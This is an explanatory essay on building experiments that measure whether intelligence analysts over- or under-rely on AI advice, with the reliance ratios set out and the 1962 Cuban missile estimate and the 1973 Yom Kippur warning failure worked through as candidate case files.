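# Using Declassified Intelligence Cases to Test Whether Analysts Rely on AI Appropriately

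## What a test of reliance needs and what a past case can supply

Intelligence analysts judge what is happening, or is about to happen, where others are trying to keep it secret. The reports they work from are incomplete and often contradict one another. Analysts give their conclusions to governments and military commanders, sometimes as an estimate, a formal written assessment that often states how likely something is. Language models, a form of artificial intelligence (AI), now do part of this work by searching collections of reports, summarizing them and proposing answers. Analysts can go wrong by accepting a model's mistakes or by ignoring what it got right.

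In this research, the aid is the AI system, or a text presented as its output, whose advice a person may accept or reject. Reliance is how far the person's final judgment follows that advice. Reliance is appropriate when the person accepts correct advice and rejects wrong advice. Accepting wrong advice is over-reliance, and rejecting correct advice is under-reliance. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023), a paper on why explanations of AI advice rarely help, gives this definition of appropriate reliance as a common one, though researchers have not settled on any.

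To find out which of these analysts do, an experimenter needs questions with known answers, which past cases can supply. Governments have declassified evidence and estimates from the Soviet deployment of missiles to Cuba in 1962, the Egyptian and Syrian attack on Israel in 1973 and the dispute over Iraq's weapons in 2002. An experimenter can turn such an episode into a case file, which gives participants the background, the evidence and a question, and excludes any information from after a cut-off date set before the outcome. Participants then face the question roughly as analysts once did, except that they have an AI aid. No published experiment appears to have used a declassified case to measure human reliance on an AI aid, but experiments on simpler tasks have used most of the components such a test would need.

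### Why agreement with the aid is not enough

The number of times an analyst agrees with an AI aid does not by itself show whether the analyst relied on it appropriately. Suppose an analyst answers ten yes-or-no questions and agrees with the aid on eight. If the aid was right on all ten, the analyst wrongly rejected two of its answers, but if it was right only on the two where they disagreed, the analyst got every question wrong.

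Experimenters still report such counts. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments. Eight gave the share of decisions in which people agreed with the aid, and eight gave the share in which people changed their minds after seeing its advice. Neither figure shows whether the reliance was appropriate. Asking people how much they relied on the aid doesn't show this either. *The Devil You Don't Know* (Hood, 2023), a monograph from the US National Intelligence University, describes experienced professionals who reported relying more on advice when it came with fuller explanations, although their decisions showed that they had not.

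The test needs a known right answer, and live intelligence work seldom provides one. The National Research Council's *Intelligence Analysis for Tomorrow* (2011) lists several obstacles. Secrecy limits how far agencies can examine their own performance. A forecast can also change what happens. A government that heeds a warning may deter the attack, which makes the warning look mistaken. Outsiders also judge the agencies in public while knowing few of the details. The council contrasts intelligence analysts with meteorologists and expert bridge players, who get plenty of good feedback and whose confidence tends to match their accuracy.

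Some questions have no answer yet. *GroundWork* (2026) presents software for comparing arguments, and in its intelligence scenario an analyst weighs two competing judgments about the next five years. Nobody can yet check whether either judgment is correct, and the developers instead evaluated the tool through worked scenarios and expert feedback.

One solution is to create test material with a known answer. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) asked 32 intelligence analysts whether images were real or AI-generated. Invented cases provide known answers for text. *LLM Augmentations to support Analytical Reasoning over Multiple Documents* (2024) tests language models on "Crescent", a set of reports about a fictional plot to carry out three synchronized attacks. The models described the individual documents well enough but never guessed that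 a suspicious ship might carry dangerous cargo. The weakness of an invented case is that its author decides which clues exist and how well they fit together, whereas the misleading reports in a real case misled someone, or could have.

### Two judgments with the advice in between

The usual design comes from older research on how people take advice from other people. A participant answers a question alone, sees the aid's advice, and answers again. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) explain in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* that without the first answer, researchers cannot tell whether a participant who ends up wrong after wrong advice had been right before seeing it or was wrong all along.

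The participant's first answer, the AI's advice and the participant's final answer can each be right or wrong, which makes eight combinations. Schemmer and colleagues leave out the four in which the advice repeats the first answer, because nobody can tell whether the participant relied on the AI or on their own judgment. They build two ratios from the other four.

Relative AI reliance = (starts wrong, receives right advice, ends right) ÷ (starts wrong, receives right advice)

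Relative self-reliance = (starts right, receives wrong advice, ends right) ÷ (starts right, receives wrong advice)

Both run from 0 to 1. A low value of relative AI reliance means under-reliance, and a low value of relative self-reliance means over-reliance.

An invented example shows what the ratios measure. A hundred analysts answer one yes-or-no question, and 60 get it right on their own. The experimenter then splits them into two halves, each with 30 people who started right and 20 who started wrong, and gives one half right advice and the other half wrong advice. Nobody changes an answer that the aid agrees with. The table compares this group with a second group of a hundred that differs only in how its members respond to advice that contradicts them.

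| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Started wrong, received right advice | 20 | 20 |
| of these, switched to the right answer | 12 | 4 |
| Relative AI reliance | 12/20 = 60% | 4/20 = 20% |
| Started right, received wrong advice | 30 | 30 |
| of these, held firm | 21 | 13 |
| Relative self-reliance | 21/30 = 70% | 13/30 = 43% |
| Final answers that match the advice | 71 | 71 |
| Participants who switched | 21 | 21 |
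| Final answers that are right | 63 | 47 |

Agreement and switching are the same in both groups, but advice raised the number of right answers from 60 to 63 in the first group and lowered it to 47 in the second. The ratios also require many participants, which matters because working analysts are hard to recruit. In this example, only 20 of a hundred participants count toward one ratio and 30 toward the other.

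In their experiment, Schemmer and colleagues had 200 people from an online panel each judge whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Without explanations from the AI, relative AI reliance was about 30% and relative self-reliance about 72%. People mostly stuck to their first answer, whether or not it was correct. When the AI highlighted the words behind its verdict, relative AI reliance rose to about 39% and relative self-reliance barely changed.

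Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance can move in opposite directions. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised the first and lowered the second, so reporting only one would have given the wrong impression. A single overall score can also hide such differences. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that explanations raised appropriate reliance overall by two to four percentage points. But when the advice was wrong, participants overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

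Later work has added to this scheme without replacing it. Of the 22 experiments in the review by Raees and Papangelis, ten use relative AI reliance, nine use relative self-reliance, and 20 take a first judgment before showing the advice. Ten studies follow an older approach that uses only the advice and the final answer. It counts participants as over-reliant if they end up wrong after wrong advice, even if they were wrong to begin with. That would seriously distort the results for a historical case that fooled most people at the time. Two studies use a third approach, which names each of the eight combinations and classifies the technology's influence as good or harmful. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* points out that researchers often conflate how people rely on advice with how good their decisions are. The last row of the table above measures decision quality, and it would change if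 more participants had started out right, even if both ratios stayed the same.

The design has its own drawback, which Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge. People who have committed to an answer may cling to it, which could explain why relative AI reliance was so low in their experiment. Committing first may also make people less gullible than they would be at work, where an analyst could well read the aid's summary before forming a view.

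### An experiment with West Point cadets

Most reliance experiments use lay people (20 of the 22 in the review). In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) instead ran a judgment-advice-judgment experiment with 236 cadets at the United States Military Academy at West Point in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries who had done the same task in 2022. The members of the public were all 25 or younger and had some university education.

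Participants had to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the taper of its wings, the shape of its wing tips and the shape of its tail. They completed five practice rounds with feedback, then ten real rounds in which parts of the aircraft were obscured and they had seven or ten seconds to look. After giving a first answer, they usually received a recommendation and could confirm or change their answer. The recommendation came from either an AI or a human analyst, with a note that the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in testing. Recommendations were right or wrong at random. In some rounds participants received no advice, and their first answer stood.

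The right answers come from the pictures. In the five easier rounds, anyone could check the visible features against a guide. A feature was completely hidden in some of the harder rounds, and Kahn and colleagues excluded all the harder rounds when they scored reliance.

Cadets switched to follow wrong AI advice in 3.9% of the easier rounds, compared with 9.0% for the public. The two groups failed to follow correct advice at almost the same rate, 44.4% for cadets and 45.1% for the public. Kahn and colleagues interpret this to mean that cadets over-relied on AI less than the public did, but did not under-rely on it any less.

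The first half of that reading is better supported than the second. Kahn and colleagues describe their sample as rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant, but it probably also includes rounds in which the two agreed from the start. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and AI advice in four of nine conditions, there should be about 524 rounds with AI advice of any kind, and the percentages are based on 516. If so, a cadet who was right, heard the AI agree and sensibly left the answer alone would count as averse to algorithms. These percentages are therefore not the two ratios, and the 44.4% is a poor measure of under-reliance.

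In a separate analysis of only the easier rounds with wrong AI advice, the estimated chance of following that advice was 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for accuracy in the practice rounds and other factors. The adjustment matters because cadets were much better at the task. They got 77% of practice rounds right, while the public got 52%, about what guessing would give.

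Cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the note about extensive testing accompanied the adviser (8.5% of rounds versus 4.6%). Kahn and colleagues interpret this as well-placed confidence. Relying more on a tested adviser may be a good habit in general, but in this experiment cadets could not tell from the note whether the advice was right.

The aircraft task does not resemble an intelligence problem. The evidence is in plain view, and the participant can check it in a few seconds. An analyst with a folder of conflicting reports cannot check the aid's answer that way, which is why a historical case is worth the trouble.

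### Building a case file

The closest thing to a model is an experiment by Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues (2025), reported in *The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence*. The task used 50 press articles on a real event, the release of sarin gas at Khan Shaykhun in Syria on April 4, 2017. Fourteen German soldiers worked with an AI tool that searched and summarized the articles, and 15 had only a keyword search. Within the 30-minute limit, the soldiers with the AI tool gave better answers overall. But the experiment did not record the soldiers' first judgments, so the results do not show who relied on the tool when. Two of the questions were trick questions whose correct answer was "none" or "nothing", and the AI search got both wrong. A study of reliance would have reported how many soldiers repeated those errors.

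A declassified case would go through much the same steps, beginning with the choice of a question. Later evidence must answer the question, and a competent person must have been able to answer it either way at the time. "Were there missiles of this type in the country on this date?" will work, but "How serious was the threat?" will not, because no later discovery could show an answer to be wrong. A large case can yield several questions, which is better than having only one.

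The researcher then chooses a cut-off date. Participants can only guess if it comes before the file holds any relevant evidence, and the aid has nothing to contribute if it comes after the answer has become obvious. The cut-off also determines which answers are reasonable, since a single new photograph can turn a fair doubt into a mistake. Nitzl and colleagues placed their participants on April 7, three days after the attack.

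Gathering the evidence is mostly archival work. A document belongs in the file only if analysts could have read it by the cut-off date. The date on its first page is not enough to establish this, since a report from an agent may take weeks to reach the people who need it. Published collections save time but are risky because their editors knew the outcome, and hindsight bias, the tendency to think a known outcome was more foreseeable than it was, can affect what they picked. The file also needs material that doesn't help answer the question. In the Khan Shaykhun task, about a third of the articles were directly relevant, another third mentioned the attack only in passing, such as in stock market news, and the rest were unrelated but contained the words "Syria" and "poison gas".

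Next the experimenter prepares the aid's advice. For a yes-or-no question, this means writing two texts, one for each answer, and randomly choosing which one each participant receives. The texts should match in length, tone and the amount of evidence they cite, or the experiment will measure which one is better written. If the original estimate was wrong, the experimenter can start from it when writing the wrong text, because competent professionals found its argument convincing.

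Writing the advice by hand is fairly common, and seven of the 22 experiments in the review simulated their AI. It also lets the experimenter decide how often the aid errs. Schemmer and colleagues had a real classifier that was right 86% of the time, but they chose the reviews shown to participants so that it was wrong on half of them, because otherwise there would have been too few errors to study. However, this means participants see an aid that is much less accurate than the one they might use at work.

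Last, the experimenter should set the scoring rule before any participant opens the file. The two ratios apply directly to yes-or-no answers, but analysts often give probabilities, and the experimenter then has to define what counts as right and what counts as switching. One option is to treat anything above 50% as a yes. Another is to measure how far people move toward the aid's answer. Someone who goes from 30% to 50% after the aid gives 70% has moved halfway. This measures reliance, but the experimenter still has to check whether the move was toward the truth.

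Nitzl and colleagues had soldiers rate propositions on a five-point scale of likelihood and took their answer key from seven experienced military analysts, who worked without a time limit. This is practical for a recent and contested event, but the scores measure how closely the soldiers agree with the experts. If the experts share a mistake, a soldier who avoids it loses marks.

### Fact, event and verdict

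A historical case can do better than a panel of experts, but only on some questions. It may settle whether something was true at the cut-off date, such as whether a country had a certain weapon, or whether an event followed, such as an attack. People also use past cases for a later judgment, by a commission or a historian, of how good the original assessment was and why it went wrong.

Facts and events often have firm answers. Photographs, inspections and captured records can establish what a country had, and an invasion is hard to dispute. But the two need slightly different handling, because a weapon's presence was already settled on the cut-off date and better evidence could in principle have revealed it. An attack may still have been undecided on that date, and a leader could have called it off. A participant who rejects the advice "they will attack" may therefore have read the evidence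 well and still score as under-reliant if the attack went ahead.

Verdicts on how well intelligence agencies performed are seldom settled. The National Research Council gives two examples in which nobody doubts what happened, but the verdict depends on which parts of the agencies' record one counts. In the first, the agencies consistently warned of Soviet instability during the final year of the Cold War and correctly predicted the coup attempt against Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991. They still looked as if they had missed the end of the Cold War, because it apparently surprised the United States. In the second, the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane on May 1, 1960. Critics often blame the agencies for the risk of those flights without crediting them for the intelligence the flights collected.

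The same division can occur within a single case. Nobody disputed that sarin was released at Khan Shaykhun. The American, British, French and German governments said that the Syrian air force had dropped it, while Syria, Russia and Iran said that conventional bombs had hit a store of gas belonging to insurgents. In April 2017, the question of whether sarin was released therefore had a firmer answer than the question of how it was released.

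The scored questions in a test of reliance should therefore concern facts and events. Suppose the aid says that the evidence does not justify a firm conclusion. To mark that advice as right or wrong, the experimenter would have to adopt someone's verdict, such as a commission's, and the two ratios would then measure how far participants agree with that verdict. The quality of a participant's reasoning is still worth studying, and *In Search of Verifiability* separates reliance graded by outcome from reliance graded by strategy. But a sensible strategy can fail on any one case, so an experimenter with a single case file can grade the outcome but learn very little about the strategy.

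## Soviet missiles in Cuba, 1962: a wrong estimate that may have been reasonable

On September 19, 1962, the heads of the American intelligence agencies approved Special National Intelligence Estimate 85-3-62, in which they judged that the Soviet Union was unlikely to put long-range missiles in Cuba. The first of those missiles had probably arrived during the previous two weeks. The estimate was wrong, but intelligence officers and historians still disagree about whether the reasoning behind it was poor.

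A case file on this episode would have a cut-off date of September 19. Its main question might be whether Soviet medium- or intermediate-range ballistic missiles, which could hit the United States, would be in Cuba at any time before the end of the year. The experimenter has to supply the end date because the estimate had none.

### The evidence on September 19

Four weeks after the missiles came to light, Lehman (1962), in *CIA Handling of the Soviet Build-up in Cuba*, set out for John McCone, the CIA's director, what the agency had known and when. Lehman's review and the cables of the time would supply most of the file:

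- Soviet ships had been sailing to Cuba in unprecedented numbers since mid-July. The CIA counted some 80 voyages in the six weeks to August 29 and believed that many of the ships carried arms. The Defense Intelligence Agency, which serves the Pentagon, thought the traffic probably reflected a planned growth in trade.
- U-2 flights on August 29 and September 5 had photographed twelve sites for the SA-2, the anti-aircraft missile that had brought down the U-2 in 1960. A CIA cable forecast about 25 sites in all. The photographs also showed an unfamiliar missile site at Banes, on the northeast coast. By September 14 analysts had concluded that it was for short-range coastal defense.
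- Refugees and agents had reported missiles for years. The CIA's files held 211 such reports from before 1962, and every one was false or described something else. By September 1962 people in Cuba really were seeing missiles, but untrained observers could not easily tell an anti-aircraft missile from a ballistic one.
- The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, and his envoys had repeatedly promised to avoid aggressive action in Cuba, according to The Wilson Quarterly's *Cuban Missile Crisis* (1982).
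- The estimators knew of no ballistic missiles that the Soviet Union had stationed abroad, even in Eastern Europe. It had sent SA-2s to several countries, including Indonesia and Egypt. An estimate from January 1962, which the State Department's *Editorial Note* on it quotes, had already described Soviet bases in the Caribbean as "unlikely for some time to come".

Some of the evidence pointed the other way. Lehman thought the estimators had given too little weight to the speed of the buildup and to the likelihood that Soviet crews were manning the new sites. In August, during Indonesia's dispute with the Netherlands, Soviet crews had also taken submarines on war patrols under nominal Indonesian command. So Moscow had just accepted some risk of fighting an American ally, though Lehman considered that risk far smaller than the risk it took in Cuba.

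One accurate clue came much earlier, on April 11, when American intelligence intercepted a personal message to a Russian in Cuba who had previously been at a Soviet missile test range. When Lehman wrote, it was the only known sign of the preparations made before late July. An experimenter could include the message because it predates the cut-off, but it would stand out more in a file of 50 documents than it did in 1962, when analysts had more than a thousand reports from observers to read.

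### What the estimators concluded

The declassified excerpt, the CIA's *The Military Buildup in Cuba* (1962), contains no odds. The estimators concluded that the buildup was mainly meant to protect Fidel Castro's government against an American attempt to overthrow it. They thought Moscow might be tempted to add light bombers, submarines or more short-range missiles. They wrote that deploying longer-range missiles would have real military value but would be "incompatible with Soviet practice to date" and would show "a far greater willingness to increase the level of risk" than Moscow had shown.

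In the body of the estimate, which Lehman quotes at length, the analysts took the possibility of Soviet missiles in Cuba more seriously. They wrote that it "must be examined carefully" and that the Soviets might see great value in defying the United States this way if they could get away with it. But the analysts judged that the Soviets would "almost certainly" expect a dangerous American reaction. Their conclusion therefore depended on assuming that Soviet leaders understood how Washington would respond and would be as cautious as before.

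Sources differ on how unlikely the estimators thought the missiles were. The day before the approval, CIA headquarters told McCone that the draft judged them "unlikely" without a radical change in Soviet policy. Lehman's phrase was "most improbable", and the head of the office that drafted the estimate later remembered "highly unlikely". An experimenter who turns the estimate into advice from an AI aid has to pick one of these phrases, or a number, and the choice affects how wrong the advice looks.

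The headquarters cable appears in the State Department's published records as *Telegram 77871 from McCone, September 18*, although it was sent to McCone. The headings of McCone's own cables wrongly list him as the recipient. Anyone who builds a case file from the headings will attribute McCone's dissent to headquarters.

### McCone's dissent

McCone, an engineer and businessman with little background in intelligence, was on honeymoon in France while the estimators worked. The State Department's *Editorial Note* traces the argument through the resulting cables. On September 7 McCone had a "hunch" about portable short-range missiles. By September 10 he could not see why the Soviets would build such costly air defenses unless they meant to hide something from American planes, such as medium-range ballistic missiles. His deputy, Marshall Carter, replied the next day that the CIA's Board of National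 Estimates, which was responsible for the estimate, still found other explanations more reasonable.

On September 16 McCone tried again in a cable, printed as State Department's *Telegram 23209 to McCone, September 16* (1962), that drew on visits to American missile sites in Britain and Italy. He could imagine the Soviets packaging a missile and its equipment so that it would be ready within hours once they had cleared a site and poured a small concrete pad. After seeing the estimate's conclusions, he objected on September 20 that a base in Cuba would give the Soviets so much bargaining power that they might take an unexpected risk. Because that objection came a day after the cut-off, it has to stay out of the file.

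McCone correctly predicted the missiles, but his reasoning was partly wrong. He expected them to arrive after the air defenses were complete, but they arrived while the air defense sites were still being built. The Soviets did want the SA-2s ready before the missiles became operational, but to protect against air attack rather than to hide the missiles. Khrushchev wrongly believed camouflage would hide them.

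The estimators could also answer McCone by pointing out that other countries had received SA-2s without having any ballistic missiles to hide. To use invented figures, suppose an analyst starts with a 10% chance that the Soviets planned to bring in ballistic missiles. The analyst thinks they would certainly build these air defenses if they had such a plan, and would have a 50% chance of building them if they didn't. Seeing the sites then doubles the odds from 1 to 9 to 2 to 9, which is a probability of about 18%. McCone could therefore be right that the sites made missiles more likely, while the estimators were also right to call missiles unlikely.

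Whether the cables belong in the file depends on whose role the participants play. The Board knew of McCone's view, but Lehman found that the officers who wrote the CIA's daily intelligence reports did not. If participants play working analysts, the experimenter could leave the cables out of the evidence and base the aid's correct advice on them and its wrong advice on the estimate. The experimenter would have to work to make the two pieces of advice match, because the cables express a suspicion in a few lines and the estimate is a long, orderly argument.

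### The photographs and the gap before them

On October 14 a U-2 took 928 photographs in six minutes over western Cuba. The next day interpreters found medium-range ballistic missiles in the photographs, near San Cristóbal, about 60 miles west of Havana, which showed that the estimate was wrong.

Holland (2005), in *The “Photo Gap” that Delayed Discovery of Missiles*, traces the delay in photographing the missiles to a White House meeting on September 10. One U-2 had recently strayed into Soviet airspace and another had gone down over China, and Secretary of State Dean Rusk feared another incident. U-2s had been crossing the whole island twice a month. The meeting replaced the next of these flights with four more cautious ones, two over international waters and two that would cross small parts of central and eastern Cuba, away from known SA-2 sites. The CIA also avoided flying when it expected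 more than 25% cloud. By Lehman's count, bad weather took up 20 of the 26 days needed to complete the program. Nobody photographed the San Cristóbal area for 45 days.

Holland argues that this gap mattered more than the mistaken estimate. His argument persuasively explains why the missiles weren't discovered until mid-October, but the gap does little to explain the error on September 19. Lehman calculated that the first missile convoys reached San Cristóbal on about September 17. Even unrestricted flights would have needed clear skies and had only about two days to detect the equipment before the agencies approved the estimate.

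A case file still has to separate what the agencies collected from what they could have collected. The National Security Archive's *Photo Gallery* includes photographs from August 29 that show no construction at San Cristóbal, because the missiles had probably not reached Cuba yet. A flight that day would have found nothing whether or not Moscow was planning to send them. Participants who read only that U-2 flights had found no ballistic missiles would reasonably count this as evidence that none were there. The file should therefore give the date and area of each flight, so that participants can see how little the lack of missiles in the photographs proves.

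Including the flight restrictions may give participants an advantage over the original analysts. Lehman reports that few, if any, of the CIA analysts working on Cuba knew that the September flights would skip the west of the island. An experimenter who wants to recreate their position would leave the restrictions out, while one who wants to test whether people notice when an AI aid treats missing evidence as reassuring would include them. Participants should not lose marks in either version for not knowing what a plane might have photographed.

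### Kent's defense and the replies

Sherman Kent, who headed the office that drafted the estimate, admitted in *A Crucial Estimate Relived* (1964) that the estimators "came down on the wrong side" but defended their reasoning. Nothing available by September 19 showed that missiles were coming. The CIA's inspector general later found eight reports that might have related to them. Kent thought two or three of these should have made analysts stop and think, but none had arrived in time. Without direct evidence, the estimators relied on Moscow's caution in earlier crises. Kent also rejected assuming the worst, because policymakers stop listening to people who always do.

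Lehman's dates support Kent on the direct evidence. Someone in Havana saw a convoy with long, canvas-covered objects on September 12, but the CIA did not circulate the report until September 21, so the case file must exclude the report even though the sighting came a week before the cut-off. McCone seems to have been less convinced. While the estimate was under discussion, he put a question mark beside a statement that there were "no valid reports" of an offensive buildup, according to a document at the National Security Archive.

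Kent's best-known explanation is weaker. He wrote that the estimators missed the decision because "we could not believe that Khrushchev could make a mistake." A study by the CIA's research staff (1964) agreed that the plan was "radically defective", but it also found that Khrushchev had believed, until at least September, that the United States would very probably acquiesce. Given that belief, sending the missiles made sense. Kent took some comfort that Washington reacted as strongly as the estimators had expected. That showed they understood Washington, but to predict Khrushchev's decision they needed to know how he expected Washington to react.

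The estimators assumed that Soviet leaders knew how angry Americans were about Castro. In *The Perils of Analysis*, Smith (2007) found no sign in Kent's article that anyone had tested this assumption. Smith recommends stating assumptions openly and using a technique such as Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), in which analysts rate each item of evidence against several hypotheses in a table. Smith grants that it is debatable whether checking the assumption would have changed the estimators' view of Khrushchev. The criticism identifies a gap in the argument, but it doesn't show that a careful analyst would have predicted missiles.

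The historian Raymond Garthoff makes a more damaging criticism. He attributes the failure mainly to a lack of "estimative empathy", meaning that American intelligence did not appreciate how much the Soviets wanted to defend Cuba and deter an attack on it. The estimators had concluded that the buildup was meant to do both, but Kent concedes that they did not argue that Moscow might see long-range missiles as an even stronger deterrent. They could have made that argument on September 19 without any new reports.

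The political scientist Amy Zegart blames the agencies' organization. According to CISAC's *Failing History*, she argues that pressure for consensus and consistency led them to play down dissent. Lehman did find that no agency dissented from the estimate. But agencies would also agree if the evidence mostly supported one conclusion, so their agreement does little to show which explanation is right.

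Opinion is still divided on whether the estimate was an analytic failure. CIA's *Sherman Kent and the Board of National Estimates*, an introduction to Kent's essays, lists it among the "greatest estimative blunders" in the history of American intelligence. Russell Jack Smith, who later ran the CIA's analytic branch, agreed with Kent that analysis had not failed. The evidence supports a view between these two. The buildup's speed, the Soviet crews and the deterrent value of missiles were all good reasons to put the probability above "highly unlikely", but none of them made missiles more likely than not.

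### If "unlikely" meant 15%

Suppose the estimators had put the chance of missiles at 15%. If they were well calibrated, about 15 of every hundred events they rated at 15% would happen. The missiles could have been one of those events, in which case the judgment was wrong even though the reasoning was sound.

A rival forecaster who thought missiles were more likely than not, as McCone did, might plausibly have said 60%, though McCone himself never gave a number. That is four times the estimators' 15%, so the outcome is modest evidence in the rival's favor. Someone who had considered the two forecasts equally credible should now be 80% confident in the rival's reading of the evidence. Someone who had trusted the estimators four times as much should now be evenly split. How much trust the estimators had earned is debatable. *Beacon and Warning*, an essay on Kent's career, describes the predictive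 record of Kent's office as decidedly mixed.

Much of the case against the estimators also depends on what probability they meant by "highly unlikely," which they never wrote down. If they meant 5%, the outcome would favor the rival by twelve to one.

A participant in a reliance experiment can be in the same position. Suppose a participant reads the file and puts the chance of missiles at 60%. An AI aid then advises 15%, with a careful argument from Soviet practice, and the participant is convinced and switches to 15%. If any answer above 50% counts as a yes, the participant has switched from a right answer to a wrong one, which lowers relative self-reliance and looks like over-reliance. But if the evidence in the file supported 15%, the aid improved the participant's judgment.

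Conversely, another participant may answer 60% on a hunch, ignore the aid without reading its argument, and get credit for holding firm. Over a hundred questions on which the evidence supports 15%, people who follow the aid's "no" will be right about 85 times, and people who insist on "yes" about 15 times. On the Cuban question alone, the participant who ignored the aid scores higher, which is one reason a test needs several cases.

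The case allows a more informative comparison because its evidence changed quickly. A second file could stop on October 3. By then the CIA had the report of the Havana convoy and another of a convoy heading toward San Cristóbal on September 17. Its analysts had concluded that the two observers might have seen the same convoy, and had marked the area for photography as a suspected ballistic missile site. Kent thought that even these reports justified no more than softening "highly unlikely" and flagging a new uncertainty. But they were a reason to rely less on the aid's 15% estimate than before.

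The experimenter could give one group the September file and another the October file, with the same wrong advice. If people weigh the aid's argument against the evidence, fewer of them should follow it in October. If just as many follow it, people are probably deferring to the aid, and the experimenter can conclude this without deciding whether 15% was a reasonable answer in September. The participants must not recognize the crisis, but working analysts may well recognize it. Smith notes that new CIA analysts brief their classmates on historical events during training, and that this crisis is one of them.

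## The Yom Kippur War, 1973: a certain event and a disputed explanation

At about two in the afternoon on October 6, 1973, Egypt and Syria attacked Israeli forces along the Suez Canal and on the Golan Heights. It was Yom Kippur, the holiest day of the Jewish year, and Israel had begun calling up its reserves only that morning. The day before, Israeli military intelligence had still rated the probability of war as "low". Nobody disputes that the attack happened, so a yes-or-no question about it has a firm answer. But Israelis still argue about why the warning came so late and who was to blame, and newly released documents keep changing what a case file could contain.

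The file should close on the evening of October 5. At 3:50 the next morning, according to the Israel State Archives, a telephone call woke Prime Minister Golda Meir with an urgent message from Zvi Zamir, the head of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service. Zamir had gone to London to meet a highly placed source and reported that Egypt and Syria were about to attack. Participants who read that message would have little left to judge. The file also needs a disguise, because the holiday alone would identify the case. Researchers who simulated this war with GPT also disguised it.

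### The conception and the evidence

Israeli analysts interpreted the evidence through an assumption later known as "the conception". The Agranat Commission (1974), the official inquiry, described its two parts: Egypt would not start a war until it had enough air power to strike deep inside Israel and cripple the main airfields, and Syria would launch an all-out attack only together with Egypt. By this reasoning, neither country would attack, because Egypt did not yet have that air power.

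Good evidence supported the assumption. One Mossad source, Ashraf Marwan, was the son-in-law of Egypt's late president Gamal Abdel Nasser and a close aide to Nasser's successor, Anwar Sadat. Marwan had supplied war plans in which Egypt would not cross the canal before neutralizing Israel's air force, according to a CIA review of Uri Bar-Joseph's book *The Angel*. He later reported, correctly, that Sadat had settled for a limited war that did not require advanced fighters or Scud missiles. Military intelligence still assumed Egypt would follow the old plan. Zamir has said that he passed on the news of the change, but Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence, denied it. Sadat had also threatened war several times without starting one, and each false alarm made the assumption look sounder.

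By October 5 there was plenty of evidence to the contrary. The table sorts some of it in the style of Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), with illustrative ratings.

| Evidence by October 5 | If the armies were only training or defending | If they were about to attack |
|---|---|---|
| Egypt still lacked the aircraft for deep strikes | Expected | Surprising, unless Egypt wanted only a limited war |
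| Egyptian forces massed along the canal in unprecedented strength | Possible, since Egypt had held similar exercises before | Expected |
| Syrian forces massed near the Golan Heights | Possible, if Syria feared an Israeli attack | Expected |
| Several sources warned of war | Possible, since earlier warnings had come to nothing | Expected |
| Soviet families began leaving Egypt and Syria | Hard to explain | Expected |

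Most of these items fit both explanations because Egypt and Syria wanted their preparations to look like training, which makes the Soviet departures especially valuable evidence. Israel learned of them on the night of October 4, and Zeira later testified that they had troubled him because he could not clearly explain them. A file that closed earlier that day would omit them and be a much harder test.

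The file should report the flights but leave out two explanations for them that came after the cut-off. In the CIA's brief for President Richard Nixon on October 6, as Tablet quotes it, analysts suggested that Moscow might be using the tension as an excuse to reduce its presence without annoying Egypt. Later that day, with the fighting under way, Henry Kissinger told Nixon in *Arab-Israeli Fighting* (1973) that the Soviets had apparently acted "in anticipation of imminent conflict".

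The experimenter must also decide which analysts the participants will play. In mid-September a CIA source described Syrian troop movements as preparations for war under the cover of training. On September 29 another report set out a Syrian plan to attack with at least four divisions on a front 80 kilometers wide. These reports went to a very small group of Americans, so a file for participants playing Israeli analysts should include them only if other records show that Israel had them. Access also varied within Israel. According to Brookings, King Hussein of Jordan flew in secretly on September 25 and warned Meir of an attack. Nobody told the intelligence officer of Israel's Northern Command about the meeting, but that officer still concluded from the Syrian reinforcements alone that Syria was preparing for war.

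### What American agencies judged

American intelligence made much the same mistake. Matthew Penney's essay in the CIA's *President Nixon and the Role of Intelligence in the 1973 Arab-Israeli War* (2013) quotes a memorandum of October 4 that called major hostilities "unlikely for the immediate future". In the next day's brief for the president, analysts noted that Egypt's exercises were larger and more realistic than earlier ones, but did not think the exercises were preparations for an offensive. Analysts wrote in an assessment issued on the day of the attack that war would make little sense for Egypt and would be "suicidal" for Syria's president.

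The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, sent a briefer to the CIA on October 4 to argue that war was coming. The CIA was skeptical, and the agencies' joint Watch Report that afternoon did not predict war, according to the Jewish Virtual Library's *NSA Review Of Intelligence Failures In The Yom Kippur War*.

The agencies began to review their performance before the end of the month. In the CIA's *Arab-Israeli Post Mortem* (1973), Director William Colby asked that working analysts be available for interviews once the pressure of the crisis eased. The reviewers finished in December. They called the evidence before the war "plentiful, ominous, and often accurate", though not conclusive, and said the analysts' conclusions were "starkly" wrong.

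Explaining the error has proved harder. The CIA states in its online introduction to the 2013 collection that its analysts did not explore whether leaders might risk losing a war to gain something politically. Yet Penney quotes a National Intelligence Estimate from May 1973 that did explore this. The estimators wrote that if Egypt attacked, it would do so "in spite of the military consequences, rather than in hope of military gains." Both statements may be true, because the introduction refers to only one part of the CIA. But an experimenter who trusted the introduction would leave a crucial document out of the file.

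The May estimate also weakens a popular explanation, shared by Kissinger, that Western analysts could not understand why Arab leaders would start an unwinnable war to restore their self-respect. Rezk challenges this cultural explanation in *Re-evaluating the Yom Kippur ‘intelligence failure’*. The estimators understood in May that Sadat might fight for political reasons, but analysts failed to see in October that he was about to do so.

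Another of Penney's explanations is that American analysts relied on Israel to know its own security position. In an experiment, participants who saw an Israeli and an American judgment in the same file might treat them as two independent opinions. An AI aid could make the same mistake and cite their agreement as confirmation. The file should therefore show that the Americans knew Israel's view and gave it a lot of weight.

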